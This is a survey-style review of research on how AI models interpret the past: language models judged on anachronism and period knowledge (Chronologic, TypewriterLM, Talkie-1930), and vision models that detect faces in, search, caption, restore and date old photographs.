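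Large models could still interpret older language. On French literary and historical works from 1542 to 1797, a GPT-5.5 system scored 81.6% when asked whether someone had ever been at a place. The same system scored 65.4% on newspapers, but that figure includes the second question, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The older texts include works as famous as Rabelais's *Gargantua*, and GPT-5.5's training data very probably included discussions of them.

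The wrong answers often presented a possibility as a fact. In one passage, Gargantua's father, Grandgousier, sees a mare that has arrived by sea at the port of Olonne. He may have seen it there, or someone may have brought it to him, so the right answer to whether he was at the port is "probably". However, 59% of the submitted predictions were that he was definitely there.

### What models know about the past

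Modern models have learned the major, well-documented events of history. To build a test for models trained on old text, Luo and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 2,148 questions about events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. It gave the right year and showed knowledge of the event in 1,744 cases, or 81%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B predicted the descriptions of 18th-century events almost as well as those of recent ones. Both results cover only events important enough to appear in a Wikipedia timeline.

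Knowledge of details is much less reliable, at least in smaller models. Boudourides also asked GPT-4.1-mini for facts about philosophers. Depending on the kind of fact, 40% to 90% of its answers appeared in neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two large public databases. Some of these answers may still be right. For example, the model named Hegel and Kant as influences on the German philosopher Kuno Fischer, which is plausible, although Wikidata lists none. But it gave Fischer's birthday as 22 April 1824 instead of 23 July 1824. Kant, on whom Fischer wrote at length, was born on 22 April 1724, so the model may have confused the two.

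The strongest models now do very well on knowledge questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. On the test in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2% and GPT-6 Astra 96.1%, while GPT-4o from 2024 scored 65.0%. Some questions ask for facts from period reference books, such as the title that Philip V held before he became king of Spain. Others test whether a model can identify what people of the period did not yet know. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. The right answer is "insufficient information", because nobody made such antennas until the 1940s.

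The total combines questions based on books from London, Boston, Bombay, Madras and Tokyo, so it could hide weaknesses on particular regions. About two-thirds of the questions concern the years after 1880. Other traditions need tests built on their own sources. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), for example, uses the Chinese imperial examination to evaluate models.

### Writing in the style of 1914

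Some social scientists hope to question simulated people from the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) compared three ways to simulate a voice from the past: prompting a modern model, fine-tuning one, and training a new model only on old books.

For the first, they gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then trained a smaller model to estimate when a text was written and compared its estimates for the continuations with those for real passages. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

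| Source of the text | Divergence from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.002 |

The estimated dates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the 21st century, and extra examples did not help. Continuing a 1913 passage about photography, GPT-4o wrote that cold light had "revolutionized the approach" to capturing images. A fine-tuned model was trained on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations. GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 26.5 billion tokens from books of 1880 to 1914. Its text sounded right for the period but often made little sense.

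A text can sound old and still contain modern ideas, so the researchers also used human judges. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people in 1914 understood differently. One was about beriberi, which doctors then often attributed to a fungus rather than a poor diet. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini answered questions based on the passages. Three experts judged whether the answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of those from GPT-4o mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned versions. The experts found this hard, and their agreement with one another was only moderate.

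In a second test, which was easier to interpret, a new group of experts saw the three models' answers beside the real passage and tried to pick out the real one. They succeeded 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o mini's 4%. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages, which cost $29.50, therefore produced fairly convincing imitations, though experts could still often detect them.

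The study tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require training only on period text. But it shows the limits of fine-tuning more clearly than the advantages of GPT-1914. Neither human test included GPT-1914, and the fine-tuned model did slightly better on the only test given to both.

### The Chronologic benchmark

Chronologic tests much newer models and requires more than imitating a period style. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels, and each includes a description of who is supposed to be answering. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu stressed that Indians took the initiative before Macaulay did. A genuine British government report from 1882 serves as a wrong answer because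 it credits Macaulay.

Underwood and colleagues avoided famous books because models may have memorised them. To test for memorisation, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. None of the 240 answers was correct.

The questions fall into three broad groups. Cloze questions ask for a missing phrase or sentence, knowledge questions ask for facts or inferences, and generation questions ask for a new passage or a line of dialogue. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marks most of the simpler answers by comparing each with the real one, without being told which is which. For harder questions, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with several real and wrong answers in turn. A Bradley-Terry model, similar to the rating system in chess, converts the results into a strength θ for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is:

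P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The next step converts the strength into a score from 0 to 100, set so that a typical real answer gets 90. For example, one question was how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have compared rifled and smooth-bore guns. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The answer scored only 16, probably because it was too confident about how the technology would develop.

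A separate model estimates the date of each answer's style. The last column of the table shows the average difference between this estimate and the requested date. A positive number means the style is too modern.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
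| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |

The generation score rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Prompting, which failed in the 2025 study, now controls style well and also affects content. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the writer, its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the model was using the description and not just producing generic old prose.

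The remaining errors are often caricatures. Characters in imitations of 19th-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where characters in the real novels would not, and the women are exaggeratedly pious. Modern phrasing can be harder to notice. An 1888 medical textbook called the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, while a current model called it the "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. Only the older wording implies a single cause.

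Reasoning models can recognise many of their own failures. They chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time when it was shown beside one of their own low-scoring answers. This suggests that models could improve by criticising and revising their drafts, though the benchmark did not test that.

The generation scores are only a rough guide to what human readers would prefer. Six human judges agreed with the automatic ranking on 69% of a set of pairs chosen to be difficult, about as often as they agreed with one another. A gap of less than about 11 points between two models may not reflect a real difference. Underwood and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of the comparison because they used Claude models as judges.

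### How TypewriterLM keeps out later text

Talkie-1930, in the last row of the table, has 13 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it only on text published before 1931, but then tuned this version with feedback from modern AI, which can introduce modern habits. Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff of 1913. Its training made about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens.

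A collection of old books still contains modern text that libraries and scanning projects have added. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes, web addresses and editors' credits. They also discarded books with poor OCR and trained a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that its vocabulary would not come from modern text.

Teaching the model to answer questions could also introduce modern language, since developers usually train on answers written by present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues instead built answers from passages written before 1913. An answer could contain only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", with small allowances for inflection and OCR errors. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked those questions for modern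 knowledge. The method therefore restricts modern wording more strictly in the answers than in the questions.

To test for leakage, they first measured how well the model predicted descriptions of historical events. The measure is bits per byte:

BPB = −ln P(text) / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

A higher value means the text is less expected. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, as expected if it had not read about the later ones. Because an average can hide a few leaked facts, Luo and colleagues also asked the model directly about 1,744 events. The version trained on the larger set of questions correctly dated and described 6.2% of the events before the cutoff and one of the 1,168 later events, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

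One success in 1,168 may understate how many events leaked into the model's training text, because the model could recall very little even of the material that belonged there. If it recalls leaked events equally rarely, one success would correspond to about 16 leaked events in the training text. This is a rough estimate from a single case, but it shows why a weak model can appear to have less leakage than it does.

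Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to library records that date a whole series by its first volume. One volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

### What a model loses without modern text

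Training only on old text greatly reduces a model's general ability. The table shows the accuracy of base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and a test of everyday common sense (HellaSwag). Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
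| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The tests' modern language accounts for part of the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B. Luo and colleagues selected HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in pre-1800 style. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, still well ahead. The rewritten questions are a modern model's imitation of old prose, so they may caricature it, a risk that Chronologic revealed.

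### Whether only period models can avoid anachronism

The argument for models like TypewriterLM is that prompting and fine-tuning do not remove what a model has learned about later events and attitudes, so this knowledge can always affect an answer. Making a model forget it is harder than deleting one fact, because the model would have to forget a whole social world. A model trained on nothing written after 1913 has no later knowledge to suppress. In their 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues therefore call training exclusively on period texts the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism".

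That guarantee holds only if every date in the training data is right, and the leaks in TypewriterLM show how hard this is to ensure. It also covers only anachronisms from after the cutoff. A model trained on text from 1700 to 1913 can still attribute the ideas of 1900 to someone in 1750. TypewriterLM defined "train" as railway carriages behind a locomotive and "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. Both senses belong to its training period, but the railway sense of "train" would be wrong throughout the 18th century. Similarly, the base version of Talkie-1930, which had no modern tuning, wrote in a style that was on average 30.2 years too modern, a much larger error than GPT-6 Astra's.

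Whether a modern or a period model is better depends on the use. GPT-6 Astra will write a more plausible letter from 1884, but studying whether people could have foreseen a war requires a period model, because lookahead bias would affect a modern one. Period models are also better for measuring how likely a statement was in the writing of the time. Underwood and colleagues tested this by checking whether models gave the real answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The base version of Talkie-1930 did so on 39.5% of cloze questions, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, did so on only 10.8% because it often preferred the more modern wording. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on period text raised its score from 8.6% to 36.2%, so researchers can get most of this benefit without training a model from scratch.

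Even if no later text leaked into its training data, a historical model would still reflect the biases of what people published and libraries kept. The book collection that dominates TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard's library and favours American publications. Books also overrepresent the educated and the wealthy. Adding more text from the same libraries would make the model more fluent but would not correct these biases. Court records and diaries would help, but clerks edited testimony, and most people left no diary.

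A historical language model captures what people wrote, which can differ from what they thought. People leave out what they take for granted and what they dare not print, so these models may not reproduce the shared mentality of past populations, as some behavioural scientists hope they will. For example, a researcher could use a period model to estimate how likely a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book was to appear in novels or newspapers. A high probability would show that such advice was common in print, but not that readers agreed with it. Authors may have repeated it so often because people were ignoring it.

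## Finding and restoring people and objects in old photographs

Old photographs leave out much of what was in front of the camera. Plates from the 1860s recorded blue light but almost no red, and newspapers later reduced photographs to black dots. Models trained on digital colour photographs have to find and name people and objects despite these losses, and restoration tools have to guess what is missing.

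### What early film recorded

*Time-Travel Rephotography* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study of portrait restoration, distinguishes three kinds of emulsion, the light-sensitive coating on a plate or film. The earliest responded only to blue and ultraviolet light. Orthochromatic emulsions, which appeared in 1873, also responded to green. Panchromatic film, which appeared in 1906, responded to red as well, but orthochromatic film remained popular for decades.

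Red light scatters beneath the skin's surface before it comes out again, which softens lines. An emulsion that doesn't record red light therefore exaggerates wrinkles and freckles, and it also darkens the lips.

A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers R, G and B from 0 to 255. Luo, Zhang and colleagues approximate the grey that each emulsion would have produced as follows:

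Blue-sensitive: B

Orthochromatic: 0.5G + 0.5B

Panchromatic: 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The table applies these formulas to three invented colours. Higher numbers are lighter.

| Subject (R, G, B) | Blue-sensitive | Orthochromatic | Panchromatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red coat (200, 40, 40) | 40 | 40 | 88 |
| Blue coat (40, 80, 200) | 200 | 140 | 82 |
| Light skin (220, 170, 140) | 140 | 155 | 182 |

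A red coat and a blue coat can look almost the same grey on panchromatic film, but on the blue-sensitive plates used in the 1860s, the red coat is nearly black and the blue one is pale. Standard software converts colour photographs to greys like those of panchromatic film, so training a model on modern photographs converted this way would not prepare it for the tones of an 1860s portrait.

Many old photographs survive only as printed reproductions. A newspaper press cannot print grey, so halftone printing breaks a picture into black dots, larger in dark areas and smaller in light ones. In a small portrait, the edge of a jaw may fall between two dots. If a library later microfilmed the newspaper and scanned the film, the scan also shows the film's grain and scratches.

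### Finding faces in newspapers and books

*Archival Faces* (Vaško, Herout and Hradiš, 2025) tested face detectors on 2,206 images from Czech libraries' scanned newspapers and books, most of them at least 60 years old. The images contain about 11,000 faces, including some on statues and in caricatures.

A detector draws a box around each face it finds. To score a box, researchers compare it with one drawn by a person, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

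IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover

Suppose a face fills a box 60 pixels square, a typical size in this dataset, and the detector draws a box of the same size ten pixels too far to the left. The boxes overlap in 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,200, so the IoU is 0.71.

Average precision (AP) measures both how many of the detector's boxes are right and how many of the real faces it finds. The calculation ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence, then averages the share of correct boxes as the list grows to include more of the faces. The main score, mean average precision (mAP), is the average of AP at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The misplaced box counts as right at the five lowest thresholds.

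| Detector | mAP | AP at IoU 0.50 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-Face, the best existing detector | 24% | 52% | 19% |
| YOLO11, trained on modern faces only | 22% | 53% | 13% |
| YOLO11 with 538 archival images | 47% | 78% | 52% |
| YOLO11 with about 1,100 archival images | 52% | 80% | 58% |
| YOLO11 with about 2,000 archival images | 54% | 82% | 60% |

The best existing detector had an mAP of 24%, but its AP was 52% at the most lenient threshold, so the lower figure does not mean that it found only a quarter of the faces. Vaško and colleagues contrast their results with scores above 96% on Wider Face, a benchmark of modern photographs. Any box with an IoU of at least 0.50 counts as correct on that benchmark, so 52% is the fairer comparison, though the gap is still large.

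Fine-tuning YOLO11 on about 1,100 archival images and 13,000 modern ones raised its mAP from 22% to 52%. Another 900 archival images added only two points. The gain was largest at the stricter threshold of 0.75, so part of the improvement probably came from learning where the annotators drew their boxes, which ran from hairline to chin and ear to ear.

The images were also harder than a random sample. To make the best use of the annotators' time, Vaško and colleagues favoured pictures in which an earlier detector's face predictions were uncertain, so existing detectors would probably do better on a typical newspaper photograph. But the training and test images came from the same libraries, so fine-tuning on the training images may improve a detector less on another country's newspapers.

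Two detectors based on transformers, a different type of network, reached mAPs of only 5% and 8% after fine-tuning on a thousand archival images. Vaško and colleagues suspect that these networks need more data.

A specialised model can also do harm if the fault it corrects is rare. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes extracting 22.6 million illustrations and other visual elements from digitised books in Harvard's library. Existing tools for turning pictures the right way up were too inaccurate on these scans, so the project trained its own model, which was right 91% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of pictures in each orientation.

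In the books, however, about 93% of pictures were already upright. If the project had followed every prediction for the 16.7 million eligible pictures, it would have wrongly turned about 1.3 million upright ones and correctly turned about 1.05 million others. It therefore turned a picture only when the model's confidence was at least 99%. It still turned 1.6 million. If the 93% estimate is right, only about 1.2 million needed turning, so the project wrongly turned at least 400,000 upright pictures.

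### Searching photographs with museum terms

Searching for a subject requires words, unlike finding a face. Museums and archives often describe photographs with terms from the Getty's Art and Architecture Thesaurus. It sorts terms into broad groups such as Objects, Activities, Agents (people and organisations) and Materials, each arranged from general to specific.

Sebastian and colleagues used these terms to search three collections with CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. The collections contain German colonial photographs, pictures by the Catalan press photographer Josep Maria Sagarra, and postwar Dutch press photographs. The score, NDCG@10, depends on how many of the first ten results are right and how high they rank:

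NDCG@10 = (1/Z) · Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here relᵢ is 1 if the result in position i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and Z is the highest possible total. Without fine-tuning, the average score across 563 terms was 0.114. For a term with at least ten matching photographs, ten results would score about that if only the third were right.

To find out why searches failed, Sebastian and colleagues measured two things for each term:

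Visual coherence = average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of the term's photographs

Text-image alignment = cos(t, ē)

The embeddings of the photographs are eᵢ and eⱼ, their average is ē, and the term's embedding is t. Low coherence means that CLIP represents the photographs as dissimilar. Low alignment means that CLIP does not associate the term with the photographs. The table splits the terms at each collection's median on both measures and gives the average NDCG@10 for each group.

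| Photographs and term | German colonial | Sagarra | Dutch press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs, term close to them | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.444 |
| Varied photographs, term close to them | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.315 |
| Similar photographs, term far from them | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
| Varied photographs, term far from them | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

The wording of the search term caused the most consistent failures. CLIP placed the photographs of "featherwork", "mineheads" and "fishing tackle" close to one another but far from the terms. In two collections, these searches did even worse than those where the photographs were both scattered and far from the term. When photographs are grouped together far from the term, they all miss the top results, whereas a few from a scattered set may land near it by chance.

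Other terms failed because their photographs varied too much for a precise search. "Generals", "studio portraits" and "automobile racing" failed this way even though each term was close to the average of its photographs. "Elections" and "drumheads" had both problems.

A term's place in the thesaurus was little help in predicting which searches would fail. Photographs of more specific things tended to look more alike, but there was almost no correlation (0.003) between how specific a term was and how well its search worked. A curator would have to test each term individually.

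The study separates problems with pictures from problems with terms, but it does not show how much of either is due to age. "Generals" and "elections" cover varied scenes in modern photographs too, and Sebastian and colleagues did not run the same searches on a modern collection. The scores may also be too favourable, because software could match only 18% of the archive's keywords for the German photographs with the thesaurus, and the matched terms are probably more common in CLIP's training data than the rest.

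### Fine-tuning CLIP on archives

Beelen and Kitcher note in *Heritage Weaver* that researchers working on heritage collections often rely on off-the-shelf models such as CLIP. Fine-tuning can improve the results a great deal. Sebastian and colleagues cite an increase from 15% to 68% in Recall@1, which is usually the share of searches whose first result is right.

*HistoryCLIP* (Alijani, Late and Kumpulainen, 2025) reports that result. The method, progressive unfreezing, first trains only the top layers of the network and lets lower layers change when improvement stalls. The project's photographs date mainly from 1900 to 1970 and come from sources such as the US National Archives, a Finnish wartime archive and a collection of war vehicles. Each source supplied both training and validation images, so the increase shows what an archive might achieve with labelled photographs of its own, but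 is weaker evidence for an archive that has none.

Sebastian and colleagues tried the same method on their three collections, and the average NDCG@10 rose from 0.114 to 0.259. A method that takes less computation, training only a small set of added weights, reached 0.252. A search would score about this well if its second and third results were right and the rest of its top ten were wrong, so a search can still be poor after its score more than doubles. The two studies used different measures, so their gains are not directly comparable.

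Fine-tuning mostly moved terms, especially broad ones, closer to their photographs in the model's representation. It did little to bring varied photographs closer to each other, so it should help someone searching for "featherwork" more than someone searching for "generals". For varied subjects, Sebastian and colleagues suggest browsing by category or starting from an example picture, though they have not tested either.

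### Captions written by vision-language models

Larger vision-language models can describe a picture in sentences, which could make uncatalogued photographs searchable and give blind readers access to them. In *Seeing History Unseen*, Mähr and Twente (2025) had four inexpensive models describe 20 items from a project on the history of Basel. Each model received the image and its catalogue entry. Twenty-one humanities scholars then ranked the four descriptions of each item.

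No model was clearly better than the others, and even top-ranked descriptions contained errors. For a 1992 leaflet from a group called Freiräume für Frauen ("free spaces for women"), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite described two people walking down a staircase, but they were walking up it. Fourteen of the 21 scholars ranked this description first. Their instructions were to consider whether a description was concise and covered the main visual features, and accuracy was not a main criterion.

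Another item was an antisemitic caricature from 1898 about the nationalisation of Swiss railways. Llama 4 Maverick correctly called it antisemitic, but then described Helvetia, the figure who represents Switzerland, as begging "a rich Jew" for money. Mähr and Twente object that this presents a stereotype as a neutral description, and suggest that the model took it from the catalogue entry or its training data. A better description would attribute the stereotype to the artist rather than leave it out, since a blind reader needs to know what the caricature shows.

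Only four of the 20 items were photographs, and Mähr and Twente checked a selection of the descriptions without counting the errors. The study therefore shows what kinds of error to look for, but not how common they are in captions of old photographs.

Harvard's book project used captions on a far larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano wrote 18.5 million of the captions in the final dataset, using each picture and the text of the page around it. The model was prompted to describe only what was visible and to use the text only where it clearly related to the picture. In one case, the scanner had accidentally captured a finger on a page about the soroban, a Japanese abacus, and the model's caption described a person demonstrating a soroban, with beads above and below a central beam.

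When a picture contains little information, the text around it can determine the model's caption, much as expectations determine how a model reads a faded name. *Institutional Books* reports that discarding doubtful pictures removed most such captions, but it gives no accuracy figure for the captions that remain. Both projects used small models, and stronger ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

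### Matching faces

Face matching software estimates whether two pictures show the same person. It turns each face into an embedding and reports a match if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real matches but also produces more false ones.

Large archives make false matches likely even when the software is accurate. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000. If a family historian compares a portrait with 100,000 faces in an archive, the software will return about ten strangers, whether or not the right person is there. Old emulsions may cause further errors, because the same face could have heavier lines and darker lips on a plate from 1865 than on later film.

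*ArtFace* (Poh, George and Marcel) studies a related problem, identifying the sitters in historical paintings. Face recognition models that work well on photographs did poorly on paintings, partly because paintings look different from the training data and partly because two portraits of the same person can vary so much. Old photographs are closer to the training data, so these results probably overstate how hard it is to identify people in them.

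Documented misidentifications in old photographs are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that face recognition software is reliable. If the software gives an unknown sitter the wrong name, there may be no other portrait or record to check the name against. The software also cannot match a face that its detector missed.

### Restoration and colourisation

Restoration software removes damage and blur, and colourisation software adds colour to black-and-white pictures. Both must predict information the photograph did not record. If a point on a blue-sensitive plate corresponds to a blue value of 140, its red and green values could each be anything from 0 to 255, which leaves 65,536 possible colours. The software predicts one based on the pictures it was trained on.

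Luo, Zhang and colleagues restored portraits with StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic modern faces from lists of numbers. In simplified form, their method searches for the list z that minimises the difference between an old photograph I and an artificially aged version of the generated face:

z* = argmin over z of distance(D(G(z)), I)

G is the generator, and D simulates the old camera by applying the formula for the emulsion, adjusting the contrast and adding blur. Many faces could fit the same photograph, so the method first generates a "sibling", a modern-looking face that resembles the sitter. The final portrait takes its colours and skin texture from the sibling.

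This method can correct distortions caused by old film, but its main weakness is that it can also change a person's real features. Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue that the film probably exaggerated the deep lines in a portrait of Abraham Lincoln from about 1863, and their version has smoother skin. But they also acknowledge that the method changed the wrinkles on his forehead. A viewer cannot tell which of the missing lines came from the film and which were Lincoln's own. The method also changed the shape of Franz Kafka's right eye and of Gandhi's glasses.

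The choice of emulsion also matters. When the researchers treated the Lincoln portrait as panchromatic, the result had exaggerated wrinkles and unnatural colours. If a photograph's date allows more than one emulsion, the user can choose whichever gives the best result. Because the sitter is no longer there for comparison, the user may end up choosing the face that best fits their expectations.

The sibling can misrepresent a person more seriously. For portraits of the British queen Mary of Teck and the Black American businesswoman Madam C. J. Walker, it appeared to have a different gender or ethnicity from the sitter, which affected the final picture. Luo, Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of the faces that StyleGAN generated were White and 10.1% were Black, and report that this makes their method tend towards lighter skin for some portraits. They expect more balanced training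 data to help, but it would still not reveal a particular sitter's skin tone.

Tools that restore and colourise old photographs are difficult to test because the true colours are usually unknown. Luo, Zhang and colleagues got around this by having a photographer take pictures of living people with both an antique dry-plate process and a digital camera. The plates greatly exaggerated pimples and freckles. Existing restoration and colourisation tools, applied in sequence, exaggerated them further. Their new method came closer to the digital photographs but made the skin slightly too smooth. Neither approach could reliably recover the right colours.

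The larger test used 224 portraits of historical figures and 39 judges, who preferred the new method 59% of the time and the best existing sequence of tools 29% of the time. But the judges were choosing the "higher-quality portrait", so the result does not show which was the better likeness.

Current chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can restore or colourise a photograph by generating a new image from it. They may make better guesses than a 2021 system, especially about clothes and hairstyles that were rare in the older system's training data. A user can also supply evidence from outside the photograph, such as a written description of someone's eye colour. Without such evidence, even a better model cannot recover a colour the plate did not record.

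Restoring old photographs may not help models analyse them. Stacchio, Angeli and colleagues (2020), in *IMAGO*, tried removing noise from scanned Italian family photographs and sharpening them with AI before training models to classify them by date and subject. The improvement was negligible, so they used the original scans.

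## How models judge the period of an image

A model can judge the period of an image by estimating its date, putting it in chronological order with other images, or noticing something in it that does not belong to its period. A model may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. For example, a model that dates photographs from 1920 and 1950 to 1940 and 1970 has their order right, although both dates are 20 years out. Dates that are only two years out can still give the wrong order, as when a model dates photographs from 1950 and 1953 to 1952 and 1951. A model may also recognise from the clothes that a street scene is set in 1905 but overlook a traffic cone on the pavement.

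### Right dates for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. For photographs, the obvious shortcut is whether the image is in colour. Suppose that 90% of the photographs from before 1970 in a training set are black and white, and 90% of the later ones are in colour. A model that assigns every black-and-white photograph to the earlier period and every colour photograph to the later one will be right 90% of the time on that set, without using evidence such as cars or hairstyles. In the archive of a newspaper that used black-and-white film until the 1990s, the same rule will misdate every black-and-white photograph from after 1970.

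Some methods date a photograph using a cue that has a clear link to the year it was taken. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (2025) adds a person's apparent age to their known year of birth, so a sitter born in 1870 who looks 35 gives a date of 1905. A historian can check both numbers. The method works only when the sitter's identity is known, and early plates exaggerate wrinkles, which could make the sitter look older and the date too late.

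Chatbots can explain their dates in words, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the date. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *GTPred*, compared the two. They collected 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years from a website that explains the answers to a game of guessing when and where a picture was taken. One explanation dates a rally to 1966 from joke signs about a member of the Beatles. For a single year, the score is:

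Year score = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / T)

Here ŷ is the model's year, y is the true year, and T is the error at which the score reaches zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 15 models, at 0.876. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini all scored between 0.734 and 0.738, but their explanations differed in quality. When GPT-5.1 judged the explanations against the website's, its own scored 0.74, GPT-4.1's 0.70 and o4-mini's 0.63. With Grok-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-5.1, and o4-mini was still last.

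Even a good explanation is weak evidence of how a model dated an image, because the model can write a plausible one for a date it reached by a shortcut. A better test is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes.

### Press photographs dated too early

*Blind Dates* (Barancová, Wevers and van Noord, 2023) describes an early test of this kind, which used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The dataset contained 39,866 photographs from a Dutch press agency, dated 1950 to 1999 and nearly all black and white. For each photograph in a fifth of the dataset, OpenCLIP chose the best match among sentences such as "a photograph from the year 1962".

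The mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years between the estimate and the true date, was 15.8. If equal numbers of photographs came from each year, always answering 1975 would give an MAE of about 12.5. OpenCLIP tended to choose dates that were too early. When Barancová and colleagues colourised the photographs with software, the MAE fell to 13.2 and the estimates moved towards later years. The estimate for one photograph taken in 1999 changed from 1952 to the correct year. But greyness does not explain every error, since OpenCLIP dated the grey version of a photograph taken in 1952 to 1999 and the colourised version to 1954.

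Barancová and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on OpenCLIP's embeddings of the other photographs, which they call fine-tuning. The MAE fell to 6.65, the bias towards early dates disappeared, and colourising no longer helped. The embeddings must therefore have contained a lot of information about dates that OpenCLIP could not connect with the wording of the prompt, much as CLIP groups photographs of featherwork without connecting them to the term.

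This training removed the bias, probably because greyness could not help the classifier date photographs in this archive, where one from 1995 is as grey as one from 1955. Training on an archive that switched from black-and-white to colour film could teach a model the shortcut again.

The average dating error was about 5.5 years for photographs with people in them and 7.2 years for those without. Errors were also smaller for photographs with cars or buses, but larger for those with bicycles, boats, trains or horses. Barancová and colleagues suggest that clothes, hairstyles and vehicle designs change quickly enough to reveal the date, although they did not test this by removing these features from the pictures.

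### How embeddings arrange the years

*A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) studied where years fall in the embeddings of models like CLIP. Its dataset, TIME10k, has 10,091 pictures of cars, mobile phones, ships, musical instruments, aircraft and weapons. The labels give the year each object first appeared, so a 2015 photograph of a car introduced in 1960 is labelled 1960. For an archivist, such a date gives only the earliest year the photograph could have been taken.

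The models dated each picture by choosing the text that matched it best, as OpenCLIP did, but with one text for each year from 1700 to 2024. The best of 37 models had a mean absolute error of 6.2 years. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. One model's average error was 48 years when the text was just the year, and 7.4 years when the text was "Was built in the year" followed by the year.

Tekaya and colleagues found that the embeddings of the 325 years lie along a curve in roughly chronological order. When they reduced CLIP's embeddings to a single dimension, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. About 13 dimensions, out of 512 or more, were enough to date the pictures almost as well as the full embeddings. Part of this order may come from the digits, since "1901" and "1902" are similar as text. The pictures they plotted also fell close to the right part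 of the curve, which is stronger evidence of historical knowledge.

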